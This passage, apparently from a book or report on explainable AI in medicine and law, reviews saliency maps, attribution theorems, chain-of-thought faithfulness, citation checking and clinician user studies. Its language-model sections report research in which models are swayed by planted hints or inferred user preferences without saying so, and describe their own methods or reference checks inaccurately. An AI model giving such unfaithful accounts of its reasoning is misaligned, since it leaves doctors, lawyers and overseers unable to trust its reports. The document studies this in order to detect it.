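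*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used images containing more than one object, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label. Guided Backprop passed this test, although it had failed an earlier one in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights. It may be good enough to show which of two separate objects a network relied on, but not sensitive enough for other purposes.

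Passing this test shows only that the explanation method can reveal causes similar to the planted one. A letter in the corner has a location, so a heat map can show it. If the pneumonia scans were all slightly overexposed, the cause would be spread over the whole image and no red patch could represent it. Developers should therefore plant several shortcuts, especially ones the hospital's own records might contain.

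### When two methods disagree

Running a second explanation method on the same case is easy, and the results often differ. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how strongly maps from Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME were concentrated on the chest. For one network, the Grad-CAM and SHAP measurements correlated at 0.66 to 0.79, but LIME's correlation with them was as low as 0.06. For another network, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well, and Grad-CAM differed from both.

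Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, because a gradient, a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. But a doctor who takes each of them as "the reason" will get at least one false impression. Agreement is also little evidence that the methods are right. When Sadanandan and Behzadan tested six methods on MedGemma, the scores from four correlated negatively with how much each patch mattered (−0.18 to −0.28), and the other two had correlations near zero.

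Clinicians may not mind if two explanation methods disagree. Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in intensive care, who looked at a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient's condition sets off the hospital's alarm. The prototype listed three main factors from each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method put the vital sign that triggered the alarm at the top, while the second left it out. For another patient, both methods included that sign but ranked it differently.

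Three participants said that different evidence could lead to the same decision. Three, including at least one of the same people, warned that confusing factors might make them less certain. Twelve linked their trust to whether the tool matched their own thinking, and one neonatal doctor preferred a method because it fitted "my ground truth". These participants were judging whether an explanation was plausible. Even if an explanation matches the vital sign that triggered the alarm, it may not be faithful to the network, which made its prediction before the alarm and may have used something else.

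Every alert in the interviews was correct, so the clinicians' tolerance of conflicting reasons did no harm. Rahman and colleagues therefore could not find out whether conflicting reasons would help a clinician spot a false alarm, or whether the clinician would just pick the more agreeable reason.

### Heat maps for chest X-rays

Researchers have tested medical heat maps mostly by comparing them with areas that radiologists marked. This measures localisation rather than faithfulness. If a network identifies a collapsed lung from the chest drain used to treat it, a faithful map will mark the drain instead of the lung.

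Arun and colleagues compared eight explanation methods on networks that detect pneumonia and pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse). A method scored 1 if its map marked exactly the right pixels. For pneumothorax, the best method scored 0.224. A baseline that averaged the areas marked in other patients, and so gave the same map for everyone, scored 0.142. Only one method was clearly better than this baseline. A network trained to outline the pneumothorax scored 0.404. For pneumonia, the best method scored 0.519, the baseline 0.465 and the trained network 0.596.

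On both datasets, XRAI located abnormalities most accurately but failed the randomisation test, so its maps were not a reliable guide to what the network had learned. Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to mark abnormalities if the doctor needs to know where they are.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and three others marked the same scans. The heat maps and the second group's marks were then scored against the outlines. Grad-CAM was generally the best heat-map method, but its hottest point fell inside the outline nearly 30% less often than the radiologists' chosen point did. Grad-CAM did worst on findings with small or complicated shapes, such as lung lesions. The network was excellent at detecting tubes and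 other devices, yet the hottest point landed on them only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether the network or the heat map causes such misses.

Maps from newer networks still often miss the areas that radiologists outline. On scans from the same benchmark, Chapagai and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's hottest point was inside the outline for 58% of findings with an older type of network and 38% with the newer vision transformer, compared with 89% for radiologists. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's study of vision-language models, at most 22% of a map's total weight fell inside the radiologists' outlines.

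Networks designed to show locations do better. *CLARiTy* (2025) presents a transformer that located 15% or 23% of nodules to a fairly strict standard, depending on image resolution, while none of the earlier methods compared located more than 1.3%. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 heat maps from an older network. Only 37 marked the right slice of the scan, and none marked the core of the lesion. The transformer's maps were better. These results measure how well the maps show location, and *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns in its title against treating such gains as evidence that an explanation is true of the network.

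A more practical use of heat maps is to help doctors notice when an output is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions per network, at the hospital that supplied the training data and at hospitals elsewhere in the United States and in Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were false. For each finding, they measured how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest.

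At the training hospital, this measure was almost useless for separating true findings from false ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, it scored 0.48 for the older network and 0.52 for the transformer. The network's confidence, measured by how far its output was above the threshold, scored about 0.65. In Vietnam, 57% of the older network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the more confident half lowered that share to 42%, while keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50%.

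The maps had this problem even though they had passed the randomisation test, which showed that they depended on the network's weights. For that older network, a map of this kind is mathematically a rearrangement of the score, so it can't supply independent evidence about whether the score is right. A network can also respond to the correct part of a scan and still misread it. Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, and a radiologist might notice subtler signs of trouble. Even so, a hospital that wants a warning of likely errors should begin with the network's confidence, checked on the hospital's own patients.

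### What an attribution cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that Shapley values, integrated gradients and similar methods can't reliably show how an output would respond to a small change in one input, although people often use them for that. This result is more general than the failures above, which might be due to the particular networks or datasets.

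The theorem covers attributions that have two properties:

- They are complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between this output and the average output for some reference cases.
- They are linear, meaning that if a network simply adds up a separate function of each input, an input's share depends only on its own function.

Both properties sound desirable, but an example shows the problem. Suppose two networks score applicants for risk, and debts affect the score separately from everything else. The reference case is an applicant whose debts are 20% of income, and both networks give that applicant 10 points for debts.

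In the first network, each extra percentage point of debt adds one point, so an applicant at 45% gets 35 points. In the second, the points rise to 50 at 40% and then fall to 35 at 45%. Both networks therefore give the applicant at 45% the same attribution for debts, +25. If the applicant pays debts down to 42%, the points fall to 32 in the first network but rise to 44 in the second. Someone who sees only the +25 can't tell whether paying down debts will lower or raise the points.

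The theorem assumes that the network is flexible enough to bend like this away from the applicant's own values, as ordinary deep networks are, and that some reference cases lie outside the range of changes in question. Under those assumptions, any rule for reading the answer off the attribution satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Sensitivity is how often the rule detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity is how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. Each is measured on the network where the rule does worst. Tossing a coin also gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

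This rules out a guarantee, but attributions may still be useful for the networks people train, which may rarely bend in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could be used to predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result matters less in practice, because the experiments tested single pixels and doctors ask about whole regions.

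*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions when some inputs are correlated. It also proves a more encouraging result for attributions that score a group of inputs together. This result supports the earlier suggestion to show a doctor the joint effect of two findings as a separate item.

A test made for one specific question escapes the theorem, because it reruns the network instead of reading a summary. To learn what happens at 42%, the lender enters 42%. To learn whether an X-ray network uses a watermark, the developer alters the watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs a simple test of this kind needs. If the tester tries n random values of one input within a range δ, and the output can't change faster than L per unit of input, the chance of detecting an effect of size ε is

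1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. For ten inputs that may change together, the same test needs roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. A hospital seldom knows L for its network, so these figures indicate how many runs the test needs but don't guarantee those detection rates. They show why it is much easier to answer a narrow question, such as whether one debt figure or one marker matters, than to explain why the network gave a particular output.

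### The same tests on a model-based system

The lender's points score passes most of these tests by construction. Removing one missed payment lowers the score by exactly 3 points. If the lender changed those 3 points to 5, the printed reasons would change too, because they are the numbers the system adds up. Adebayo and colleagues make the same point about a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is its weights. If somebody planted a bad rule in MYCIN, it would appear in the trace whenever the program used it.

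Deleting a finding is also cleaner in a Bayesian network, which can calculate a probability from whichever findings remain. Testers don't have to replace the deleted finding with a substitute, such as a grey square in an image or a value that couldn't occur alongside the patient's other findings.

A faithful explanation can be unstable. An applicant with two missed payments and debts at 39% of income scores 6 and gets the loan. With debts at 41%, the same applicant scores 8 and the lender refuses the loan. The explanation changes abruptly because the rule does, but the lender may still want a rule with smaller steps.

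Two explanations of the same calculation can also disagree. In the earlier examples, the order of counting changed a finding's share, and the comparison group changed the main reason for a refusal. Each explanation was correct for a different question, so the lender or hospital has to choose one question and use it consistently.

In a hybrid system, the network that turns a scan or a letter into named facts needs the same tests as any other deep network.

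## Checking explanations that language models write themselves

A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, right or wrong, so an explanation that sounds right is very weak evidence that the answer is correct. Doctors and lawyers need different checks for reasoning that the model wrote before its answer, justifications that it wrote afterwards, and citations to sources.

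### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can affect the answer, because the model produces each word from all the text so far, including its own. But that text also includes the prompt, and something in the prompt can decide the answer without appearing in the steps.

The hint test looks for such hidden influences. A tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a clue that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the answer changes to C, the clue very probably caused the change, so faithful reasoning should mention it. The score is

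faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the clue / all answers that changed to the hinted option.

If the clue changes 100 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 25 of those cases, the rate is 25%.

Turpin and colleagues used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and found that suggested answers and similar clues swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clues that swayed it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

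Young ran the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and got rates from 40% to 90%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, nearly double its earlier figure, but Young's hints were more explicit, the standard for counting a mention was broader, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Two methods of judging the same 10,276 changed answers gave overall rates of 70% and 83%. A rate therefore means little without the details of the test, though comparisons within one test are more reliable. In Young's test, the models' reasoning mentioned 79% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 54% of those citing a professor's opinion, and 36% of those referring to the model's own supposed earlier answer. A doctor who tells the model what they suspect gives it a hint much like the professor's opinion.

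Users often see only the final answer, which mentions hints far less than the reasoning does. By Young's rough keyword count, hints appeared in about 88% of the reasoning but only 29% of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

The results on medical questions are worse. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions, each with an added line naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74%, 80% and 85% of the time. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 92% to 27%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of the cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. A model may treat such a direct hint as an instruction, so less direct hints might influence it less. But when an explanation leaves out the hint, the reader still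 can't tell where the answer came from.

Newer models have the same weakness. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They planted signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, in either the user's message or the output of a software tool. They counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. For every model, this was less common when the signs came through the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points, and less common when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes. Instructing the models to state how each source had shaped the answer did not reliably fix this. The instruction narrowed the gap in unmentioned influence between the tool and the user's message for seven models and widened it for four.

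A hospital assistant that searches a patient's record works in much the same way, and a colleague's mistaken guess in an old note could act as the hint. Gema and colleagues did not test diagnosis, so the effect may be larger or smaller on clinical questions.

Another test is to remove a stated reason from the question and ask the model again. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. Removing a listed concept changed the answer only 23% of the time. When Afolabi and colleagues removed the passages behind single reasoning steps, about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

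These figures probably make the explanations look less faithful than they are. As *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out, removing one step can't show whether the step was unnecessary or duplicated evidence still in the question. Similarly, covering one of two infected lungs may barely change an X-ray network's score. Bolla and colleagues found that removing a step changed right answers 21% of the time and wrong answers 40% of the time. They suspect that models reach many right answers by shortcuts, but redundancy may also explain the difference, because easy questions contain more clues than a model needs. In addition, a model with only a slight preference for a wrong answer may switch after any small change.

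A doctor can still use a model's written reasoning as an argument. If each step is medically sound and the conclusion follows, the argument holds whether or not the model reached its answer that way. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment with radiology cases in which step-by-step reasoning seemed to help physicians judge whether the output was right. But the doctor can't infer from the reasoning that nothing else influenced the answer.

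### Justifications written after the answer

When a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model writes new text, which may describe a different method from the one it used. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's response to the preeclampsia case, also asked it to add 36 and 59. It answered 95 and, when asked how, described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. But the model had instead used one path through its network to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit.

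A justification can also be true and still mislead the person who acts on it. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) gave twenty language models the rules, a request and the decision to deny it, and had them explain the denial. The rules came from seven systems, including US public housing, food assistance and student aid. A program that applied the same rules exactly could calculate whether changing the facts in an explanation would reverse the decision.

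In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above $100,000 and owned a home suitable to live in. Either fact alone bars admission. Gemma-4-12B, a small model, explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. If the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, the housing agency would still refuse it because of the home.

An explanation gives the applicant a way out only if it names at least one changeable fact from every separate reason for the denial. If R₁, R₂, … are the sets of facts that would each be enough to cause a denial, and C is the set of changeable facts that the explanation names, the condition is

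C must share at least one fact with each of R₁, R₂, ….

In the housing case, R₁ contains only the assets and R₂ contains only the home, so C has to contain both. If one fact appeared in both sets, naming that fact alone would be enough.

On denials with several reasons, the five leading commercial models met this condition in 92% to 99% of explanations, and the smallest group of open models in 23% to 70%. With four or more separate reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. The test is lenient, because an explanation passes if at least one possible change to the facts it names would reverse the denial. When Arunkumar V had 13 models address the applicant directly and tested the changes they proposed, the advice worked in only 8% to 56% of explanations. Eleven of those models were small, and the cases were artificial combinations of facts, so real applicants might fare better or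 worse.

When a denial had several reasons, checking whether the stated reasons were true barely helped identify the failures. Asking GPT-6 Luna, another language model, whether acting on the explanation would work identified them very well. An agency or lender that owns the rule can do better by rerunning the application with the stated change, as the loan specification earlier required. It can also calculate all the reasons first and give them to the language model. Three small models given the full list met the condition in 95% of explanations on average.

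Some applicants are barred by something they can't change, such as their citizenship. Their letters should explain that nothing they change will help, but Arunkumar V did not measure whether the models' letters include this.

### Putting another system's output into words

Hospitals and lenders can also use a language model to turn another system's output into readable prose, but the model usually has no access to how that system works. Arunkumar V tested a similar situation by withholding the rules from Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model in the study. The share of its explanations that met the condition fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% for public housing. The model had to guess which rules applied, and an applicant couldn't tell from the explanation that it was guessing.

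*RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which a conventional classifier predicts whether a patient has diabetes. Separately, a language model looks up medical reference texts, makes its own prediction and explains it. The clinician sees that explanation only if the two predictions match, which they did for 82% of the test patients.

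The matching rule catches cases where the two models give different answers, but the clinician still reads one model's reasons for another model's output. Two models can give the same answer for different reasons. In the pairs that Bolla and colleagues compared, the models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but on average only 9% of the concepts that either model cited appeared in both lists. Wording may explain part of that gap, since a single model's lists also differed a lot between runs. The reference texts make the medical statements more reliable, but they contain nothing about how the classifier reached its prediction.

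Mannocci and colleagues also describe a closer link, in which the language model receives the classifier's prediction with a feature attribution from LIME and rewrites them. If the attribution lists blood glucose as raising the risk and age as lowering it, the rewrite might leave out age, reverse its direction, add family history because diabetes often runs in families, or turn "raised the score" into "caused the disease". A program should therefore insert the factors, directions and numbers itself and leave only the connecting words to the language model. Someone can then check the finished text by comparing the factors it mentions with those in the attribution. An accurate rewrite of an unfaithful attribution will still be unfaithful to the classifier.

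### Checking a citation

To check a citation, the user has to find out whether the source exists, whether it contains the claim attributed to it, and whether it supports the conclusion in this case.

Invented sources are still common when a model writes references from memory. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references for each of 1,000 scientific papers, without letting it search. They checked the titles and authors against four databases and verified 78% of the references at low reasoning effort and 85% at high effort. At high effort, another 8% were possible matches and 7% had no acceptable match. A failed search doesn't prove that a source is invented, because the database may lack it. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) makes the same point about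 law, where the measured rate of invented citations depends on how complete the database is.

GPT-5.5 also produced summaries of its reasoning, and some described checking whether a reference was real. The model had no search tool, so it couldn't have looked anything up. At a given level of effort, answers whose summaries described such checks did not consistently contain more real references.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case on invented citations, a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had checked a decision by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT had replied that it was. His professional duties required him to look the decision up in a legal database.

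Automatic checkers can help lawyers but cannot yet replace them. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. The best system, which used GPT-5 with search tools, found 84% of the errors. It scored 55% on a measure that also counts false alarms, which implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were wrong.

A model may cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving false AI output, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters, a filing cited a real authority for something the authority didn't support. Specialist legal research tools search for documents before answering, but in an older test, 17% to 33% of their responses still contained false or unsupported statements. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose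 author had admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent figures for medicine in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave 14 models sections of four clinical guidelines and 222 questions answerable from them. Each model had to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim, so that a clinician could check the claim without opening the guideline. Another language model then assessed whether the quotes supported the claims, and its assessments agreed closely with those of two human judges.

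| Model | Claims with an accurate quote | Claims that the quotes fully support | After adding passages from the same guideline sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36% | 13% | 29% |

In most of the failures, the claim included a detail that was missing from the quote. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, and attached a quote that gave the dose but not when to start. The last column shows that the guideline often contained the missing detail. Other claims overstated the strength of a recommendation or extended it to patients it didn't cover. A clinician who sees an accurate quote beside such a claim may easily overlook the difference.

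A source can also match the model's claim exactly and still not support the conclusion. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) lists what a lawyer has to confirm, including the jurisdiction, date and stage of the case. A 2015 Texas decision may be real and correctly summarised but may not help a client in Ohio, or a later court may have overruled it. Similarly, a guideline on blood pressure in adults may not apply to a pregnant patient, or may be out of date. Zhang and colleagues warn that a fully supported claim can still be clinically wrong.

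### What models do when they have no answer

Wrong citations are especially likely when no suitable source is available. Demir gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several statements described the ruling it cited. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, none did, and the right response was "none of these". Six ordinary language models chose a ruling in 38% to 86% of those cases. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%. It also wrongly rejected all the options in 26% of the questions that had a correct one. For a lawyer, that is usually the less serious mistake, since it leads to an extra search, while a wrong ruling may end up in a brief. The number of wrong citations halved when the best ordinary model's answer was accepted only if a second model of Jev's kind agreed.

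### Verifying the claim instead of the model

A user who has checked a model's citation can justify passing on the answer without knowing why the model gave it or whether its written reasoning was faithful. If a lawyer reads a decision and confirms that it says what the brief claims, applies to the case and is still good law, the claim is sound even if the model picked the decision for a bad reason. The lawyer relies on the decision, and the model only helped to find it. The same is true of a doctor who confirms a dose in the current guideline.

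This works only if the user does the checking, which can take longer than it appears when an answer comes with quotes. GPT-5.4's quotes fully support a claim 76% of the time. If an answer makes three claims and the chances are independent, the quotes fully support all three in only 44% of answers. At Claude Opus 5's rate of 37%, they do so in 5%. Otherwise, the doctor has to open the guideline, and might have done better to start there. The doctor also has to be able to judge whether the source applies, which is harder outside their own specialty.

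Checking an answer's citations doesn't reveal what the answer leaves out. The public housing explanation accurately cited a real regulation that applied to the family, but it left out the second reason for the denial. Or suppose a doctor mentions that they suspect gallstones, and the model replies with five true, well-sourced facts that fit gallstones and none that point to preeclampsia. The answer could lead the doctor to miss a dangerous condition. The model's real reasons matter again here, because the doctor's hint may have determined which facts it chose. The doctor can test for this by asking again in a new conversation without mentioning gallstones, and by asking for evidence against the diagnosis.

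Some conclusions can't be checked against a source. A guideline may allow patients with a risk of death below 3% to go home, but it can't establish that this patient's risk is 2.5%. A court decision can set out the test for negligence without settling whether a client should accept an offer of $40,000. Citations support the general premises, but someone still has to apply them to the individual. If the professional can do that from the checked premises, the conclusion is their own judgement and they can explain it that way. If only the model can do it, as with a risk estimate that no doctor could work out unaided, the professional needs evidence of how often the model is right about similar people.

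## Testing explanations on the people who will use them

An explanation can match the system's computation exactly without improving the professional's decisions. Testing whether it helps requires giving real users a set of cases and counting their mistakes with and without the explanation.

### Separating the explanation from the output

A test should have users work alone, with the system's output, and with both the output and its explanation. Comparing the first two conditions shows what the output contributes, and comparing the last two shows what the explanation adds.

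Experiments often leave out the condition in which people see the model's prediction without an explanation. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted whether treatment would control a patient's lung cancer, first unaided and then with both a statistical model's prediction and a SHAP explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, but the prediction alone might have produced that increase.

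The test cases must also include some that the system gets wrong. Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, gave 121 telehealth providers a mock-up AI that diagnosed strep throat from photographs. It came with its accuracy figures, a chart of the features behind the diagnosis, or similar cases. The providers were more accurate with it than with a standard scoring rule. But the mock-up was right every time, so the study could not show whether the explanations would also have led providers to accept a wrong diagnosis.

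If everyone goes through the conditions in the same order, improvement from practice can look like a benefit of the explanation. Testers can avoid this by randomising the order or assigning people to separate groups.

### Why agreement is the wrong measure

Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80 of 100 cases, and a doctor decides each time whether to follow it.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
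|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed, of 80 | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs followed, of 20 | 10 | 18 |
| All outputs followed | 74 | 94 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 78 |

A supplier could present the rise in agreement with the system from 74 to 94 as a great success, even though the doctor now follows nearly twice as many wrong outputs. Without explanations, the doctor followed 80% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. They have almost lost that ability with explanations, following 95% of right outputs and 90% of wrong ones.

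Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. It rises from 74 to 78 because the system is usually right, and a doctor who followed every output without checking it would score 80. The explanations prevent 12 rejections of right outputs but cause 8 more acceptances of wrong ones, so they do net harm if accepting a wrong output is more than one and a half times as bad as rejecting a right one.

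The aim is appropriate reliance, which Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) define in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* as relying on the system when it is better than one's own estimate and not when it is worse. Over-reliance is relying on it when it is worse, and under-reliance is not relying on it when it is better.

When the answer is a number, testers can measure how far the user moved towards the system:

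weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |system's estimate − first estimate|.

If a doctor first estimates 180 days, the system predicts 200 and the doctor settles on 195, the doctor has moved 15 of the 20 days toward the system's prediction, a weight of 0.75. This reliance is appropriate if the true figure is 205, but it is over-reliance if the true figure is 170. Agreement between the doctor and the system can't measure this influence, because it also counts cases where the doctor would have given the same answer anyway.

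Trust ratings are a poor substitute for any of these measures. In Gomez and colleagues' experiment, providers agreed with the AI more often than with the scoring rule, but they said they trusted the AI less and asked for more confirmatory tests.

### What happens when the system is wrong

The largest medical experiment on this question used a deliberately biased model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions and viewed chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each participant was asked to assess two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with the biased one. Randomly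 selected participants also saw image-based explanations.

| | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost with the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped somewhat or made things slightly worse. Even at the favourable end of the interval, clinicians would have done better with no AI than with the biased model and its explanations.

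Nicolson and colleagues ran all three conditions with ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Each clinician assessed 65 images per stage. The explanations came from a prototype network.

The average error was 23.5 days when the clinicians worked alone, 15.7 days with the network's estimate, and 14.3 days with the estimate and explanation. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and ten clinicians are too few to tell whether the explanations helped. By a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, the explanations' effect could have been anywhere from a reduction in error of between six and seven days to an increase of nearly four.

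Responses also varied widely between clinicians. One agreed with the network 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate with explanations, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to be those whose estimates had improved. Explanations made the group slightly more confident on average but had no clear effect on trust or appropriate reliance.

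On its own, the network had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians made its estimates worse even when they had explanations. The task was unfamiliar, because sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye. The result might be different in work they do every day.

### Heat maps, examples and concepts

Most experiments on medical images are small. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The median number of clinicians was ten, and only eight studies had a low risk of bias. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 reported an improvement. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians accepting wrong outputs, and just two found that they did.

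Heat maps and other feature attributions, which 37 of the studies used, do worst in the better experiments. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The heat map's added benefit was not significant, and when it led them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the system gave them more detail. In a third, 45 emergency physicians used Grad-CAM maps in their routine work and did not change their diagnoses. Heat maps also don't seem to prevent automation bias. In an experiment with 92 radiologists, they did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. The review discusses this experiment but doesn't count it because people had designed the explanations by hand.

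Ud Din and colleagues find example-based explanations, such as similar past cases and counterfactual images, more promising. When 16 clinicians saw similar cases, their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In a study of ten clinicians, showing them evidence for and against a diagnosis improved their accuracy and helped them judge when to trust the system. Both approaches may help because comparing cases or weighing two arguments requires clinicians to think.

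But the strongest study in this group is weak evidence about doctors' decisions. Its 118 participants weren't experts, and it showed only that they understood, trusted and liked counterfactual images more than heat maps. In a study of six clinicians, however, prototypes and concept scores raised their confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

Explanations in terms of medical concepts have a similar record. In a study across six hospitals, 46 clinicians found explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in about three-quarters of cases. Seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately with interactive concept explanations. Ten radiologists in other studies found heat maps unhelpful for the same task. Examples and concepts are reasonable to try before heat maps, but a hospital shouldn't assume they will prevent mistakes.

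### Experiments in which explanations helped

Doctors who don't specialise in reading scans may gain the most from being shown where to look. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 222 physicians chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis and sometimes a mark showing where the problem was. The mark improved accuracy by 5.7% among emergency and internal medicine doctors, who then did about as well as radiologists.

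Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which was not statistically significant. The two gains are too close for the experiment to show that specialists benefit less. All the advice was correct, so the experiment is evidence that a mark helps doctors accept good advice, but it doesn't show how a mark affects their response to bad advice.

In another experiment, 220 US physicians, most of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the relevant part of the image, and others saw a typical image of the suggested diagnosis. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the box were clearly more accurate (93% versus 85%). When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 24% with the box and 26% with the typical image, a difference too small to favor either explanation.

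The physicians also agreed with the advice more quickly when they saw a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. A box may therefore save time and reduce under-reliance without protecting against errors. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than none.

People drew or chose the explanations in that experiment, and Gomez and colleagues also used a mock-up. Such experiments can show how useful a good explanation would be, but a real heat map may mark the wrong place. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) excluded 19 papers that used simulated AI for a similar reason.

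The timing of an explanation may matter as much as its form. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) tested eight professionals who mark brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. The professionals scored recordings by hand, with a network's detections, or with detections plus explanations and confidence scores. When they scored a recording themselves and then used the AI as a check, the version with explanations improved their detection of individual events by a median of about 30% over the version without them.

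This is a good result from people doing their real job, but only eight took part. They received explanations and confidence scores together, so either could have produced the gain. The researchers also measured accuracy partly against the clinical standard used to train the network, which favours people who agree with the network. Checking with explanations took longer, and most participants preferred to have the AI's help from the start.

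### Explanations in words

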